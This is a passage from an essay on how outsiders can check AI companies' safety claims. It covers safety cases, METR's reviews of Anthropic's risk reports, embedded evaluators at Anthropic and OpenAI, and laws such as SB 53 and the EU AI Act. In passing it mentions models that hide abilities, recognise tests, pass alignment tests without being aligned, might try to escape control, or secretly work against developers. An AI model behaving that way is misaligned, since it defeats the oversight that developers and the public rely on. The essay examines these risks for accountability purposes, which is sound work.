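The published cases show that safety commitments influence companies without firmly constraining them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon what it wanted, but four companies weakened their promises to pause. The motives are hard to separate because different ones can lead to the same announcement. OpenAI may have shelved its model because deception is dangerous, because customers would have complained, or because the government had restricted one of its models three months earlier and might do so again.

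Cases in which a company's principles conflict with its commercial interests are more useful. Anthropic's limits on military use lost it government business, but they probably also pleased employees and customers who dislike surveillance. Stronger evidence would be a restriction that a company kept even though it lost the company money and nobody outside knew about it. Outsiders would learn of such a case only if someone opened the company's records.

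## What would make the claim checkable?

Opening a company's records helps only if the company has made a claim that the records could contradict. "Our AI is safe and responsible" is too vague for that. For an outsider to check a claim, it must identify the system and its use, the harms it covers and leaves out, and the people who might suffer them. It also needs a threshold, evidence, someone accountable for it, and a consequence if it proves false.

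The FCA's testing scheme, for example, is meant to help banks "develop, assess and deploy safe and responsible AI". A bank in the scheme could turn that phrase into the following claim about its loan model (the details are invented).

| Element | What the bank could state |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of the loan model, with the bank's approval rules |
| Use | Decisions on personal loans of up to £10,000 in Britain |
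| Harms covered | Refusing people who would have repaid, and doing so more often in one ethnic group than another |
| Harms excluded | Theft of customers' data; loans that borrowers cannot afford; job losses among loan officers |
| People affected | Everyone who applies, including those the bank refuses |
| Threshold | At most 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants refused, and a gap of at most one percentage point between any two groups |
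| Evidence | A yearly trial in which the bank lends to a random sample of applicants whatever their score, with results open to an outside auditor |
| Responsible party | The head of lending |
| Consequence | The bank stops using the model within two days, reconsiders its refusals and compensates people it wrongly refused |

The bank needs the trial because it doesn't normally find out whether someone it refused would have repaid. The trial also has to be large. Suppose the model wrongly refuses about 4 per cent of creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. With 1,000 creditworthy applicants from each group, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 1.7 percentage points, so the bank could not tell whether it had met its one-point limit. With 10,000 from each group, the margin falls to about half a point. A bank that cannot afford a trial of that size would have to set a looser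 limit or state less confidence in its result.

A checkable claim can still describe a bad product. A bank that set a limit of 30 per cent on wrongful refusals might meet it every year. But customers and regulators could object to that limit, which they couldn't do if the bank only called itself responsible.

### Safety cases

A safety case is one way to present the evidence for such a claim. The method began in the British nuclear industry more than 60 years ago, according to Fearnley and Habli, and is now established practice in transport and energy.

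For the loan model, the main claim would be that wrongful refusals stay within the two limits. Three smaller claims could support it: the applicants in the trial resemble the bank's current applicants, the model stayed within the limits during the trial, and the bank would notice and act if the model got worse. Each needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of applicants' ages and incomes, the trial results, and a record of a drill in which staff switched the model off. If the bank started lending to students, a reviewer could see that the first supporting claim no longer held, even though the trial results had not changed.

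This case could be complete without mentioning data theft, because its main claim is only about refusals. Similarly, a safety case for the hiring program in Leeds could be complete even if it dealt only with the theft of applicants' data. The argument misleads people only when someone shortens its conclusion to "the program is safe". Fearnley and Habli want safety cases to explain why the developer gave some risks more weight than others and to state who made those trade-offs.

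Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models whose aims conflict with what people want, rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reader who rejects the conclusion can therefore point to the claim they think is wrong.

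The company still writes the argument, and it can argue badly for a true conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

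Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that companies' claims about loss of control are ready for this kind of checking. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that these claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may have learned only to pass the test. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone tries to certify safety cases. METR does such investigations, so it would benefit, but it would also be open to criticism because other scientists could check its work.

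### Evaluators inside the companies

Until the autumn of 2026, AI companies could often stop their outside evaluators from publishing. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing and made the agreement's terms confidential. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. Anthropic could veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it made no redactions. Readers learn less from a favourable review if the company could have blocked a critical one.

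Evaluators also tended to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a model for months before the public can. The risk during that time depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model doesn't examine.

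On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

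METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the work and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but let METR use its models for free.

This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true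 figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The original wording could mean 1.97, but it could also mean 1.3, which would have left Anthropic far from its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

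METR itself estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The benchmark data suggested 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The published threshold was still useful. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the threshold with METR's public findings on 6 November and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

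Readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. That reason is serious, since faster progress elsewhere might increase the danger, but the redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could not discuss.

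A company can share confidential material with public authorities without revealing it to competitors. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic declined. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked again for a confidential copy, to be provided by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing material but does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence.

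### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, whose tasks are much more specific than Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
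| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

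Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce gets six weeks, starting in early December, and takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, it cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious gap because the dangers that embedded evaluators are supposed to catch can arise before a model is released.

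Because the assessors published their terms, outsiders could compare them with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She added that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's commitment (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

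A more basic objection is that METR may not be independent enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges doubts that these staff would meet the independence rules for financial auditors. METR's criticism of the August report shows that it will publish unwelcome findings despite those ties. But unlike a bank supervisor, METR can only publish its findings, not force a company to act on them.

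None of OpenAI's four assessments would examine whether the hiring program in Leeds treats women fairly, because they deal with deception, safeguards and training.

### Laws that hold companies to their promises

Some laws now require companies to keep promises they could otherwise drop. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish and justify it within 30 days. The law also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

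New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times the most California can seek for a single violation.

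An early dispute under California's SB 53 showed how much compliance can depend on the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with High hacking abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, and that it had complied. A court could resolve this kind of ambiguity, but a company can also avoid future disputes by committing to less in its framework.

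These laws also keep the frameworks' narrow scope. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

### Misleading claims and compensation

Consumer law can cover more kinds of harm because it generally prohibits deceptive advertising on any subject. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Evolv, which sold AI-powered security scanners to schools. The commission said that Evolv had exaggerated how well its scanners detected weapons, and that one had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

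Two months earlier, the attorney general of Texas had settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general thought was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures.

In both cases, officials could compare a fairly specific claim with evidence. American courts often dismiss vague praise as "puffery", which no reasonable customer would rely on, and a company could argue that "safe and responsible" is puffery. Consumer law may therefore encourage companies to be vague, since a precise claim is easier to prove false. The duties to publish in California and the EU encourage them to be specific, but apply only to the largest models.

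Liability law compensates people for injury, so a victim need not show that anyone made a false claim. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive on defective products will expressly cover software, including AI. Someone who suffers physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm will be able to seek compensation without proving negligence. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This would help the patient whose chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but not an applicant whom a loan model wrongly refused, because the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

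### Who chooses what to measure?

Demanding checkable claims may lead companies to focus on what is easiest to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, for example, covers well-specified tasks, and gains on those may not carry over to open-ended work. The bank in the table can count wrongful refusals, but it would struggle to measure the humiliation of being refused without a reason. If managers earn bonuses for meeting the threshold, they have little reason to spend money on anything it doesn't cover.

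The people affected could help choose the harms and the threshold, as Habli recommends for judgements about acceptable risk. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried something similar for a model's behaviour by asking about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result. The participants had a say in what the model should do, but Anthropic decided how to turn their votes into training and whether to use the model.

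The bank could recruit a panel of past applicants, including some it had refused. They might care less about a one-point gap between groups than about getting a reason they can understand and a person to appeal to. An auditor could check both by interviewing refused applicants and reading a sample of their refusal letters, without reducing the answers to a single score. But the bank could ignore a panel that only gives advice, much as a company can ignore an ethics board without a veto. The bank's claim would therefore need another row listing what the panel asked for, which requests the bank refused, and who refused them.
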